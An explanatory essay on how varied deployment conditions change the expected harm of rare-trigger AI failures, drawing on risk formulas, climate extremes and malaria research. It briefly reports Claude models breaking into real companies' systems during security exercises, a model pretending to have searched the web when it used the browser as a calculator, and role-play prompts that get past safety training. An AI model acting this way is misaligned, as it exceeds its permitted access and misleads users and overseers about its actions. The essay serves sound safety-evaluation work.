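# How variation in deployment affects the expected harm from rare-trigger AI failures

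## Rare-trigger failures and what it means for deployment to vary

A widely used AI system runs with many different inputs, instructions, tools, users and surroundings. The *deployment condition* of a single use is everything about that use that can affect the system's behaviour. A *trigger* is a feature of the deployment condition that makes a particular failure likely. Developers tend to find failures with common triggers quickly. A *rare-trigger failure* occurs only under triggers that ordinary use seldom produces, so it can go undetected through long testing and months of normal use. Variation in deployment can mean several different things, and whether it makes such failures more or less harmful overall depends on what varies.

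Conventional software also has failures of this kind, which the US standards agency NIST studied between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most software failures, and all or nearly all failures involve between one and six. A two-factor fault might appear only when an altitude reading is zero and a volume is below 2.2. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) described a web server in which single values caused about 40% of failures, pairs another 30%, and combinations of three or fewer almost 90% in total.

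AI products get such faults from the software around the model. The AI company Anthropic described one on its engineering blog. A bug in its coding assistant, Claude Code, dropped the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. The bug arose where three components interacted, and only in sessions that had gone stale. It got past code reviews and several layers of tests, and the engineers needed more than a week to find it.

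The model itself can also fail this way. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs. Yet when Anthropic simulated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The transcripts cover all sorts of work, so seven runs among them is not a failure rate for any particular use. Still, this is the pattern one would expect from a rare trigger, with almost no failures across the whole record but frequent failures when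 the triggering circumstances occur.

### A constructed example

Invented numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose an office assistant handles a million tasks a day for many companies. It deletes files it should keep, but only when three circumstances coincide:

- the user has come back to a session after more than a day away (1 task in 100);
- the storage service returns an error partway through (1 in 200);
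- the instructions ask the assistant to clear out old files (1 in 50).

If the three occur independently, they coincide in one task in a million, or about once a day. When they do, the assistant deletes the wrong files half the time. Staff notice and restore the files in four cases out of five. Otherwise, the customer loses $50,000.

### The formula for expected harm

*Expected harm* is the average harm over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a period with N uses,

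expected harm = N × Σ q(c) × p(c) × h(c)

where the sum runs over all deployment conditions c. Here q(c) is the share of uses that take place under condition c, p(c) is the probability that the system fails there, and h(c) is the average harm that a failure there does. In words: the number of uses, times the average over deployment conditions of failure probability times harm.

For the office assistant, p(c) is zero unless the three circumstances meet. For that combination, q is one in a million, p is one half, and h is 10,000 dollars (a one-in-five chance of losing 50,000). At a million tasks a day, the expected harm is therefore 5,000 dollars a day.

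This sum holds even if the uses are not independent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, points out that expected losses add up, while "dependence matters for everything beyond the mean". But the formula requires the harm from one failure to stay the same however many others occur, which is not always the case.

The harm term splits further, in a way that helps whoever runs the system. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

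P(failure) × P(harm given failure, at a given level of automation) × average severity of the harm.

Their worked example is a lender that makes 1,000 AI-assisted loan decisions a month. The model fails in 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures reach a customer, and the expected loss is $1.275 million a month. With reviewers who catch 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000, although the model's failure rate is unchanged. The figures are made up, and the size of the saving follows from the assumed skill of the reviewers. But the example does show how a deployer can reduce expected harm without changing the model. Reducing the failure probability is mostly up to the developer, but the chance that a failure causes harm depends on approval steps, the power to override, and how fast someone notices, all of which the deployer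 can change.

This matters particularly for rare triggers, because the deployer usually does not know what the trigger is. Asking for confirmation before every deletion would reduce the office assistant's expected harm even if nobody worked out that stale sessions and storage errors were involved. A cap on how many files one task may delete would also reduce it, by limiting severity.

Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure probability does not depend on how the system is deployed, but they note exceptions. For example, a heavily automated system may handle more decisions and so meet more odd cases. Srivastava drops the assumption in *R-BED*, which defines every factor for a configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and operating context. The evaluator must then measure the failure rate under a stated distribution of uses. This is the right approach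 for rare-trigger failures, because the overall failure rate is the sum of q(c) × p(c), where q(c) is how often case c arises and p(c) is the probability of failure in that case. The rate can therefore change tenfold when the customers change, even if the model stays the same. Srivastava also counts harm from misuse separately, since someone who picks the input on purpose does not draw it from q.

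### Distributions, variance and tails

The shares q(c) form a *probability distribution*, a list of the possibilities and their chances, which add up to one. When the feature is a number, such as the length of a document, *variance* measures how spread out the distribution is by taking the average squared distance from the mean. The *tail* is the rare, extreme end of the distribution.

Two deployments can have the same variance but different chances of an extreme input. Suppose half of an assistant's documents have 190 pages and half have 210, so the mean is 200 and the variance is 100. A second set has the same mean and variance if 99% of its documents have 200 pages, one in 200 has 100 pages and one in 200 has 300. An assistant that breaks down above 250 pages never fails on the first set but fails on one in 200 documents in the second. Many features of a deployment condition, such as the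 language or the set of tools, are not numbers, so "the variance of deployment" means little unless it refers to a specific numerical quantity.

An average success rate gives even less information about the tail. If the office assistant completes 97% of its tasks, fixing the deletion fault would raise that figure by 0.00005 percentage points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason. It calls safety violations a "tail phenomenon", and an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. For comparison, it cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

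Testing for such rates directly takes a great many trials. By Srivastava's figures, 29 trials without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 such trials, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The office assistant deletes the wrong files in one task in two million. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate higher than that would take about six million trials without a failure, all drawn from real patterns of use.

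OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has come closest to testing of this sort. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The method can count a habit like "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, some 700 times as often as the office assistant's deletions. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, they note, would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. (Researchers at Anthropic have tried to extrapolate from small tests instead, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes.)

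### Four kinds of variation, and volume

At least four different changes go by the name of more varied deployment.

Tasks can vary more widely while their average stays the same. For example, tasks that used to involve between 15 and 25 files might now involve between two and 200, with the mean still at 20. Statisticians call this a *mean-preserving spread*. It is the simplest case to reason about but probably the least common in practice, because real changes in use rarely leave the average unchanged.

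**New kinds of use.** When a law firm starts sending the assistant scanned contracts, q(c) becomes positive where it used to be zero. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that use of Claude.ai had diversified since the previous November. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19%. New uses could explain that drop, but so could a more even spread among existing uses. New uses can also be harmless. If the office assistant starts receiving an additional million harmless recipe requests a day, its failure rate per task halves and the total harm stays the same.

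Deployment can vary over time, with all uses shifting together. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations hour by hour and found that personal matters made up around 35% of them on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Failure rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions explain some of that variation.

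Shifts like these matter for the office assistant because its trigger requires a storage error and a stale session to coincide. Suppose all storage errors fall on one day in 50, when the service has an outage and a quarter of tasks hit an error. The long-run error rate is still 1 in 200, and the trigger still occurs once a day on average, but it now occurs 50 times on the outage day and never on other days. Suppose outages also leave users stuck, so that one session in ten is stale on the outage day, with slightly fewer on other days to keep the average at 1 in 100. The trigger now occurs 500 times on the outage day, or ten times a day on average. Storage errors and stale sessions are each exactly as common as before, but the expected harm, by the formula, is ten times as large.

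**Uncertainty about what the conditions are.** Here the uses stay the same, but the evaluator does not know q. If the trigger might occur in one task in 10 million or one in 100,000, and both seem equally likely, the expected number is about five a day, nearly all of it from the worse possibility. How much a wrong q matters in practice is not settled. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ramble on past 20,000 tokens (word fragments) under different artificial distributions of prompts. For one Nvidia model, the rate was 55% under one distribution and less than 1% under another. The errors seem much smaller with real traffic. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of using the previous model's conversations in place of the new model's own, the largest error across their 20 categories was about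 2.5-fold. But those were mostly behaviours common enough to count. When a trigger requires several independent circumstances, the errors multiply. If each of the office assistant's three circumstances is twice as common as its makers believe, the trigger is eight times as common as they believe.

Increasing the number of uses is separate from all of these because it raises N without changing q. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives expected failures as the number of queries times the failure probability, so doubling the traffic doubles the expected harm. The chance of at least one failure also rises towards one. The office assistant has a 39% chance of a wrongful deletion on any given day and a 97% chance in any given week. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes improbable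 events as becoming "eventual certainties" in large-scale use. Products that gain users usually gain new kinds of use too, so a rising incident count does not by itself show that variety is to blame. The obvious first check is whether the number of incidents divided by N has also risen.

### Why the harm could go either way

Scatter can increase harm because an assistant that would otherwise see only 15 to 25 files then sometimes sees 200 and can fail on them. The same outage also shows how scatter can reduce harm. Over 50 days, the office assistant meets its trigger 50 times and deletes the wrong files 25 times, if stale sessions stay as common as ever. Suppose the staff can restore at most five deletions a day. When every customer relies on one storage service, all 25 deletions happen on the same day, and at least 20 customers lose their files for good. If the customers are instead divided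 among 50 services that have their bad days at different times, there are still 25 deletions, but they come about one every two days. The staff restore four in five, and only about five customers lose files for good. The variety cuts permanent losses by about three quarters without preventing any failures, but it also exposes the assistant to 50 styles of error message, any of which might set off a failure that the original service never would have.

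## When more spread makes a fixed limit easier to cross

In the simplest model of a rare failure, a single number, the *stress*, measures how demanding a deployment condition is for the system. The system fails whenever the stress exceeds a fixed *failure threshold*, and never fails otherwise. For an assistant that breaks down on documents of more than 250 pages, the stress is the page count and the threshold is 250. Hardly any AI system is this simple, but the model gives a definite answer to whether more spread raises or lowers the failure rate, based on assumptions that can be checked.

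### The formula

Suppose the stress follows a *normal distribution*, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and *standard deviation* σ (the square root of the variance, which has the same units as the stress). If the threshold is c, it lies

z = (c − μ) / σ

standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of failure in a single use is

P = 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point z standard deviations above its mean.

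More spread means a larger σ with the same μ, which moves z closer to zero and P closer to one half. P therefore rises if the mean is below the threshold (positive z) and falls if the mean is above it (negative z). P approaches one half because a very wide bell curve has nearly half its area on each side of any fixed point. For example, if the typical document is under the length limit, more variation in length puts more documents over it, but if the typical document is too long, more variation brings more of them under it.

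P is below one half only when z is positive, so the threshold for a rare failure is always above the mean. In this model, more spread therefore always makes a rare failure more common.

The effect can be large. Suppose documents average 200 pages with a standard deviation of 12.5, so the 250-page limit is four standard deviations above the average. P is about 0.00003, or 32 failures per million documents. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by a quarter, to 15.6 pages, the limit is 3.2 standard deviations above the average and there are 687 failures per million, about 22 times as many.

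### Katz and Brown's rule

Real changes in use usually move the average too, so it helps to know which change matters more. Katz and Brown worked this out for the weather in 1992, in a paper in *Climatic Change* subtitled "variability is more important than averages". The derivation is short. If φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, then

∂P/∂μ = φ(z) / σ

∂P/∂σ = z × φ(z) / σ

so a small rise in σ has z times the effect of an equally small rise in μ. The ratio z is (c − μ)/σ, the distance to the threshold in standard deviations.

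Raising the mean document length by one page makes every document a page longer, while raising the standard deviation by one page moves each document's length away from the mean in proportion to its distance from it. A document of mean length doesn't change, and one four standard deviations above the mean gains four pages. The further a limit is above the mean, the more pages the documents near it gain when the standard deviation rises.

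In the table, the limit is 250 pages, the standard deviation starts at 12.5 pages, and the average length varies. The table compares raising the standard deviation by a quarter (3.1 pages) with raising the average by the same amount.

| Average length | Limit, in standard deviations above the mean | Failures per million | With 25% more spread | With a mean 3.1 pages higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
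| 262.5 | −1 | 841,000 | 788,000 | 894,000 |
| 237.5 | 1 | 159,000 | 212,000 | 227,000 |
| 225 | 2 | 22,800 | 54,800 | 40,100 |
| 212.5 | 3 | 1,350 | 8,200 | 2,980 |
| 200 | 4 | 32 | 687 | 88 |

When the average document is already too long, the extra spread cuts the failure rate from 84% to 79%. When the limit is one standard deviation above the average, spread and average matter about equally. When it is four above, the extra spread multiplies failures by about 22 and the higher mean multiplies them by about 2.8. That gap is wider than four to one because the rule applies to small changes, and the effects of these larger changes compound. A 1% rise in the standard deviation would add about 18% to the failures, while moving the mean by the same amount would add about 4%.

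### What climate scientists made of it

The rule was useful to climate scientists because much weather damage begins when conditions cross a limit. In *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events*, Meehl, Karl and colleagues (2000) give the example of cattle on the central Great Plains, which die in significant numbers after three days above a certain level of heat and humidity. They restate the rule on the condition that the event lies more than one standard deviation from the mean (z > 1).

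The European heatwave of 2003 may be a case where more spread made a fixed limit easier to cross. *On the importance of changes in weather variability for changes in extremes* (2013), a review on a climate blog, describes a study which found that the heatwave would have been extremely unlikely if only the mean had changed, but that a recent increase in variability could account for it. The review gives another possible explanation, that summer temperatures do not follow a bell curve. It also lists some studies that found variability had a strong influence on heatwaves, and others that found changes in the mean mattered most for how often heatwaves come and how long they last.

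Part of the disagreement is about what actually changed. The rule compares equal changes in the mean and standard deviation, but the actual changes may not be equal. *Are Changes in the Mean or Variability of Climate Signals More Important* compared US weather in 1911–1945 with that in 1976–2010. Changes in the mean were generally slightly larger than changes in the standard deviation, though the pattern varied by place. A moderate change in the mean can also make extremes much more common by itself. According to *Impacts of Climate Change Singularities*, part of a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, higher average rainfall alone could turn a 100-year flood into a 25-year flood. On a bell curve, that increase in frequency would take either a rise in the mean of just under 0.6 standard deviations or a standard deviation a third larger.

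The factor z also appears in calculations of how hot the hottest day gets, not only how often a limit is crossed. Simolo and Corti (2022), in *Quantifying the role of variability in future intensification of heat extremes*, write the warming of the hottest day as the warming of the mean, plus z times the change in the standard deviation, plus corrections for the shape of the distribution. They applied this to climate simulations with two degrees of global warming. Changes in the mean explained at most 58% of the regional differences in how fast the hottest days and coldest nights warmed, and none in some seasons. Adding changes in the standard deviation raised the share to between 82% and 95%.

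Simolo and Corti also found that a place's existing variability affects the growing frequency of unusual heat far more than later changes in that variability do. The same arithmetic applies to documents, where narrow use gives little protection if it is close to the limit and then drifts toward it. Suppose two customers both have an average document length four standard deviations below the 250-page limit. One averages about 210 pages with a standard deviation of 10, and the other averages about 170 pages with a standard deviation of 20, so they have the same failure rate today. If both customers' documents grow by 10 pages, failures rise 43-fold for the customer with the more uniform documents and about sevenfold for the other.

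The rule can mislead when spread grows mostly on the side away from the limit. In *The pace of change of summertime temperature extremes*, McKinnon, Simpson and Williams (2024) measured how far the hottest and coldest days of each summer from 1959 to 2023 lay from the median day. Summer temperatures became more variable, mostly because the coldest days warmed more slowly than the median. The hottest days warmed at the same pace as the median, so putting the larger variance into the bell-curve formula would have predicted extra hot extremes that did not occur. Extremes can also intensify without greater variability. In a region studied in *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026), heat extremes intensify as the world warms even though their variability appears to fall.

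Variance measures spread on both sides of the mean, but a limit is on only one side. This is why *Asymmetric trends in seasonal temperature variability in instrumental records from ten stations* cites Katz and Brown's rule but adds that skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, plays a crucial role. If an assistant's users start sending many more one-page notes, the variance of document length may rise a lot without any more documents near 250 pages. A developer would do better to track the longest 1% of documents than the variance.

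Climate statisticians can separate a general shift from other changes in the extremes. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) raises the threshold with the general warming, so that a constant share of days exceeds it, and then examines whether the days above it have changed in any other way. A fixed threshold mixes the two effects. An AI system's limit usually stays fixed while its use drifts, so a fixed threshold is the right one for counting failures, though a moving one helps explain why the count changed.

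### When more variance means fewer failures

Failures can become less common even when spread increases on both sides of the mean. Suppose one task in ten puts a stress of 10 on a system and the rest put none, so the mean stress is 1 and the variance is 9. The system fails when stress exceeds 9, so 10% of tasks fail. Now suppose half of the stressful tasks become twice as stressful and the other half become harmless, perhaps because one colleague now submits the files that two used to submit separately. One task in 20 now has a stress of 20 and the rest have none. The mean is still 1, well below the threshold, and the variance has risen to 19, but only 5% of tasks fail.

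Raising the stress on the hard tasks from 10 to 20 caused no additional failures, because those tasks already failed at 10. The tasks whose stress dropped to zero stopped failing.

One might suspect that this is not really "more spread" but some trick with the variance. To rule that out, one needs a proper definition, and economists have one. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, considered four things that people might mean by saying that Y is more variable than X when both have the same mean:

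- Y is X plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever the value of X;
- everyone who dislikes risk prefers X to Y;
- Y has more weight in the tails, because some of the probability has moved outwards from the centre in a way that keeps the mean the same;
- Y has the larger variance.

They proved that the top three are equivalent, once one allows the outward moves to be repeated. The variance definition is different. A *mean-preserving spread*, properly speaking, is a change that meets the three equivalent conditions. It always raises the variance, but a rise in variance is not always a mean-preserving spread. (Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing Risk: I. A Definition – Comment*, later found an error in one of the proofs. They repaired it, and all the conclusions survived.)

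The example is a mean-preserving spread by this test, because each task that had a stress of 10 gets noise of plus or minus 10 with equal chances, and the others get none. This spread halves the failure rate.

Rothschild and Stiglitz's result also explains why. Suppose harm is a *convex* function of stress, meaning that each added unit of stress does at least as much damage as the one before. If we add noise that averages zero to a use with stress x, the upward moves add at least as much harm as the downward moves remove, so the average harm is at least what it was at x. This holds at every x, so a mean-preserving spread can never lower the expected harm. If harm is *concave*, meaning that each added unit of stress does no more damage than the one before, a mean-preserving spread can never raise the expected harm.

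A cut-off is neither convex nor concave. The harm is flat up to the threshold, jumps, and is then flat again, so it bends upwards at the foot of the jump and downwards at the top. Rothschild and Stiglitz state that for any differentiable function that is neither convex nor concave, there are three distributions, each more spread out than the one before, for which the function's average rises at one step and falls at the other. A cut-off is not differentiable, but it is easy to build such a sequence for it while keeping the mean stress at 1. If every task has a stress of 1, none fail. If the tasks are spread out so that a tenth have a stress of 10, 10% fail. If they are spread out again as in the example, 5% fail.

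A mean-preserving spread never lowers the average overshoot, which is the average amount by which stress exceeds the threshold (counting zero for tasks that stay below it). In this sequence the average overshoot is 0, then 0.1, then 0.55. If harm grows in proportion to the overshoot, as when an assistant loses every file beyond the ninth, the last step makes the expected harm more than five times larger while halving the number of failures. How harm varies with stress therefore matters as much as how stress varies between uses, including for systems that fail gradually.

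The bell-curve formula avoids the problem because it only lets the curve shift or stretch. Rothschild and Stiglitz accept that variance is a sufficient guide in that case, but they call the restriction very severe. If one replaces Φ with any other smooth distribution and only shifts or stretches it, the sign rule still holds, except where there is nothing near the threshold to move. The ratio z between the effects of spread and mean also still holds. Changes in real use are seldom just shifts or stretches. Meehl and colleagues note that for rainfall, which can never be negative and has a long upper tail, a change in the mean also changes the variance. Page counts and file counts probably behave the same way.

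### How much the shape matters

Even if the sign is right, the size of the effect may be far off. *Cantelli's inequality* gives the highest failure probability that is possible when only the mean and variance are known:

P(stress ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

To prove it, let Y be the stress measured in standard deviations from its mean, so that Y has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive number u, the quantity (Y + u)² / (k + u)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Y is at least k. Its average is therefore at least the probability that Y reaches k. That average is (1 + u²) / (k + u)², which is smallest when u = 1/k, where it equals 1 / (1 + k²).

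At four standard deviations the bound is 1 in 17, while the bell curve gives about 1 in 32,000. A real distribution can reach the bound, for example, if 16 documents in 17 have 197 pages, just under the mean of 200, and the seventeenth has 250. If no document gets that long, the probability is zero. So an evaluator who knows only that the limit is four standard deviations above the mean can conclude only that the failure rate is between 0 and 6%.

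The bound always rises with the variance when the mean is below the threshold, even if the true rate falls. In the example with stresses of 10 and 20, the bound rises from 12% to 23% while the actual failure rate falls from 10% to 5%. Someone who knows only the mean and variance therefore has a weak reason to treat added variance as a sign of higher risk, and information about the upper tail could easily overturn it.

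Most real distributions are somewhere in between. The *Student-t distribution* is a common choice for data with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. With three degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how heavy its tails are), it exceeds four standard deviations about once in 324 uses, roughly 100 times as often as the bell curve. Increasing the spread by 25% less than doubles that rate, whereas it multiplied the bell curve's rate by 22. A heavier tail means more failures to begin with and a smaller proportional increase from the same widening. The large multiples in the table therefore depend on the bell curve's very thin tail, which is the hardest part of the assumption to check.

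Small language models allow a fairly direct test of that assumption. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in the simplest mode it outputs the token with the highest score. We can treat a rare token's score minus the highest score as the stress. The model outputs the token when this gap reaches zero, so there is a single scale and a sharp threshold. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied tokens that came out between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. They measured the rates on about four billion inputs for each type of text, then tried to predict them from the mean and standard deviation of the gap, using a version of the bell-curve formula with several parameters tuned to fit.

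The formula's predictions were "barely better than outputting an optimal constant", that is, the same figure for every token. A likely reason is the shape of the tail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* fitted distributions to the same models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. The loss used for tuning was typically about five times as high with a bell curve as with a Student-t, which has heavier tails. These models have at most four layers and the inputs were random strings of tokens, so the exact figures will not carry over to commercial systems. But if the formula fails when the threshold is sharp and the scale is known, there is little reason to trust its numbers when neither is true.

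### Whether an AI system has one scale and one limit

Applying the formula to an AI system requires assuming that one number captures everything relevant about the deployment condition, that a higher number is never safer, and that the limit is the same in every use.

Hard resource limits, such as a maximum text length, a timeout, or a cap on the number of steps, come closest to this case. With these, the developer can count how many uses come near the limit without assuming a bell curve.

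Several features can sometimes be combined into one measure of stress. Suppose the stress on an assistant is the length of its task plus the number of tools involved, each measured in its own standard deviations, and that both follow bell curves and are at first independent. The limit is again four standard deviations above the mean of the total. If long tasks then begin to involve more tools, and the correlation between the two rises from 0 to 0.5, the standard deviation of the total grows by 22% and failures become about 17 times as common. This resembles the outage that made storage errors and stale sessions coincide. A developer who monitored each feature separately would miss the change, because neither feature has become more varied.

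The model can also accommodate a limit that varies somewhat from use to use. If the limit varies independently of the stress and follows a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the formula still works with √(σ² + τ²) in place of σ. The model is harder to apply if the stress depends on the limit. Meehl and colleagues describe farmers who respond to fewer frosts by planting earlier, which leaves them with as much risk of frost damage as before, or more. Similarly, people who find that an assistant can handle 200 pages may well start to send it 240.

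The assumption that a higher number is never safer is harder to satisfy. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide probably the best candidate for a general stress scale inside a language model in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded the activations. The main direction in which the roles differed ran from characters much like the models' usual helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts and bards. Conversations about coding kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the nature of AI, moved them away from it. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position. So the deployment condition does push these models along a measurable scale.

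Position on the scale is more weakly linked to harm. Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations with different combinations of role and question, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between a model's position and its rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. Far from that end, the rate of harmful replies depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far out, but the demon gave more harmful replies. No threshold on this scale would separate safe uses from unsafe ones, although the assistant end is clearly safer.

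Still, the scale is useful. When Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the assistant end, harmful replies to prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The intervention changes only positions that would be in the dangerous tail, so it is more precise than reducing variation in general. About two fifths of the harmful replies remained, so position on this scale does not account for all of them.

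Many rare triggers are not extreme values on a scale. Examples include each of the three circumstances behind the office assistant's deletions and the misconfigured internet connection in Anthropic's security exercises. For such failures, "more spread" has no definite effect until someone specifies which combinations of circumstances become more common, and by how much.

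## How curved responses turn spread into more or less harm

Many systems get gradually worse as the stress on them grows, instead of working perfectly up to a fixed limit. A *response curve* gives the failure probability, or the harm, at each level of stress. Spread can raise or lower the average failure probability or harm, depending on which way the curve bends over the range of conditions the system operates in.

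Suppose a system's failure probability at stress x is

1 / (1 + e^(5 − x))

The failure rate follows an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, passes 50% at a stress of 5 and levels off near 100%. If every task has a stress of 2, the failure rate is 4.7%. If tasks alternate between 0 and 4, the mean stress is still 2, but the failure rate rises to 13.8%. It rises because the easy tasks fail only four percentage points less often than tasks at a stress of 2 (0.7%), while the hard ones fail 22 points more often (26.9%).

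At high stress the effect reverses. With a steady stress of 8, 95% of tasks fail. If the stress alternates between 6 and 10, only 86% fail, because raising it to 10 adds few failures when almost every task already fails at 8, while lowering it to 6 lets more tasks succeed.

### Jensen's inequality

The general result is *Jensen's inequality*. If a curve is convex (bends upwards), its average over varied conditions is at least its value at the average condition, and if it is concave (bends downwards), its average is at most that value. This is the simplest case of Rothschild and Stiglitz's result on mean-preserving spreads, where the conditions are all the same before they are spread out.

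A simple formula gives the approximate size of the effect. Near the mean m, a smooth curve f is roughly

f(x) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(x − m) + ½ f″(m)(x − m)²

where f′ is the slope and f″ measures the curvature. Averaged over all conditions, the middle term vanishes, because deviations from the mean cancel out, and (x − m)² becomes the variance σ². So

average of f ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) σ²

Spread therefore changes the average harm by about half the curvature times the variance. In *Performance in a variable world*, a review of how temperature affects living things, Denny (2019) warns that this approximation can be badly wrong when conditions vary widely. The table shows how accurate the formula is for the S-shaped curve, with the mean stress fixed at 2.

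| Stress on the tasks | Variance | Failures by the formula | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 2 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Half at 0, half at 4 | 4 | 12.9% | 13.8% |
| Five in seven at 0, two in seven at 7 | 10 | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Nine in ten at 0, one in ten at 20 | 36 | 78% | 10.6% |

The formula works well until the last row, where it is off by a factor of seven. It uses only the curve's bend at a stress of 2 and assumes that bend continues upwards indefinitely, but a task at a stress of 20 can't fail more than once. The last row also most resembles a rare trigger, with conditions that are mostly harmless and occasionally extreme. As with a fixed cut-off, the widest spread here isn't the most harmful.

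Denny recommends skipping the formula and averaging the curve's values at conditions drawn at random from those that actually occur. Denny suggests more than about 30 draws are enough. That may be true for body temperatures, but 30 random tasks would almost certainly miss a condition that arises once in a million.

The formula is exact for a quadratic curve. Pickett, Thomson and colleagues (2015), in *Jensen's Inequality and the Impact of Short-Term Environmental Variability*, used such a curve to estimate how much variation reduces a wild population's growth. They combined yearly counts of black-faced spoonbills wintering in Hong Kong with daily temperatures there and on the birds' breeding grounds in Korea. Growth was highest at moderate temperatures, so the curve was concave. They estimated that seasonal and daily temperature swings cut the population's yearly growth factor to about half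 of what it would be at constant temperatures. Differences in average temperature between years had little effect. These results come from a fitted model, not an experiment, but they show how yearly averages can hide most of the variation that affects growth.

Even when failures are rare, the effect of spread depends on the shape of the curve. If the S-shaped curve moves five units to the right, so that it reaches 50% at a stress of 10, a steady stress of 2 causes 335 failures per million tasks. Alternating between 0 and 4 causes 1,259, nearly four times as many. Other curves with equally low failure rates are almost straight, and on those the same alternation would barely change the rate.

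### Malaria in cool and warm conditions

Biologists have used temperature for some of the best tests of Jensen's inequality, because in a laboratory they can hold the mean temperature constant and change only the variation. As temperature increases from a cold limit, most biological rates rise slowly, then faster, then level off at a peak and drop steeply. The curve is convex near the cold end and concave around the peak, so variation should help an organism at cold temperatures and hurt it at warm ones.

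Paaijmans, Blanford and colleagues (2010), in *Influence of climate on malaria transmission depends on daily temperature variation*, tested this with a rodent malaria parasite and the mosquito *Anopheles stephensi*. They either held the temperature constant at 16, 18, 24 or 26 °C or let it vary over the day by 6 °C above and below those means. They measured infection, the speed of the parasite's development, and the mosquito traits that determine how much malaria spreads. Daily variation generally sped these processes up around the low means and slowed them down around the high ones. They concluded that variation lets malaria spread in places whose average temperature seems too cold for it, and could block it in places that are very warm on average.

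An earlier paper, *Understanding the link between malaria risk and climate* (2009), modeled parasite development and estimated that the effect reverses at about 21 °C. Forecasts based on average temperatures would therefore underestimate malaria in cooler places and overestimate it in warmer ones. At one site in the Kenyan Highlands, the model could explain the yearly epidemics only when it included daily temperature swings.

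A later experiment measured this effect in the human malaria parasite. The parasite must mature inside a mosquito before the insect can pass it on, so a few days can decide whether the mosquito lives long enough to infect anyone. *Exploring the lower thermal limits for development of the human malaria parasite* compared a constant 18 °C with 18 °C plus or minus five degrees. According to Lab Manager's *Climate Warming Could Increase Malaria Risk in Cooler Regions*, the parasites needed as few as 31 days at the constant temperature and as few as 27 when it varied. The standard model had predicted 56 days. Correcting the response curve therefore changed the estimate by 25 days, far more than the four-day change from adding temperature variation.

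Methods that work in the laboratory don't always improve forecasts in the field. *Modelling the effects of diurnal temperature variation on malaria infection dynamics* used response curves measured at constant temperatures to predict what happens when temperature varies. This worked better than ignoring the variation when applied to laboratory mosquitoes, but it did not substantially improve predictions of how many wild mosquitoes at a site in Burkina Faso carried infectious parasites.

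### When the past matters

Averaging a response curve assumes that the response at each moment depends only on conditions at that moment. Denny points out that this isn't true of living things, which adjust to a temperature over hours or days. An animal that has just cooled to 26 °C may perform differently from one that has just warmed to it.

Krichel, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term temperature fluctuations increase disease in a Daphnia-parasite infectious disease system*, found that temperature variation had the opposite effect to the one expected from curvature. They studied a gut parasite of *Daphnia*, which are small freshwater crustaceans. Infection peaks at about 20 °C, where the curve is concave, so variation around 20 °C should reduce it. The researchers kept six populations at a constant 20 °C and exposed six others to unpredictable daily changes of up to six degrees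 in either direction. The experiment ran for 228 days, and they compared infection over the last 78, after it had settled down. In the varying populations, more animals had the parasite, and they carried more of it on average.

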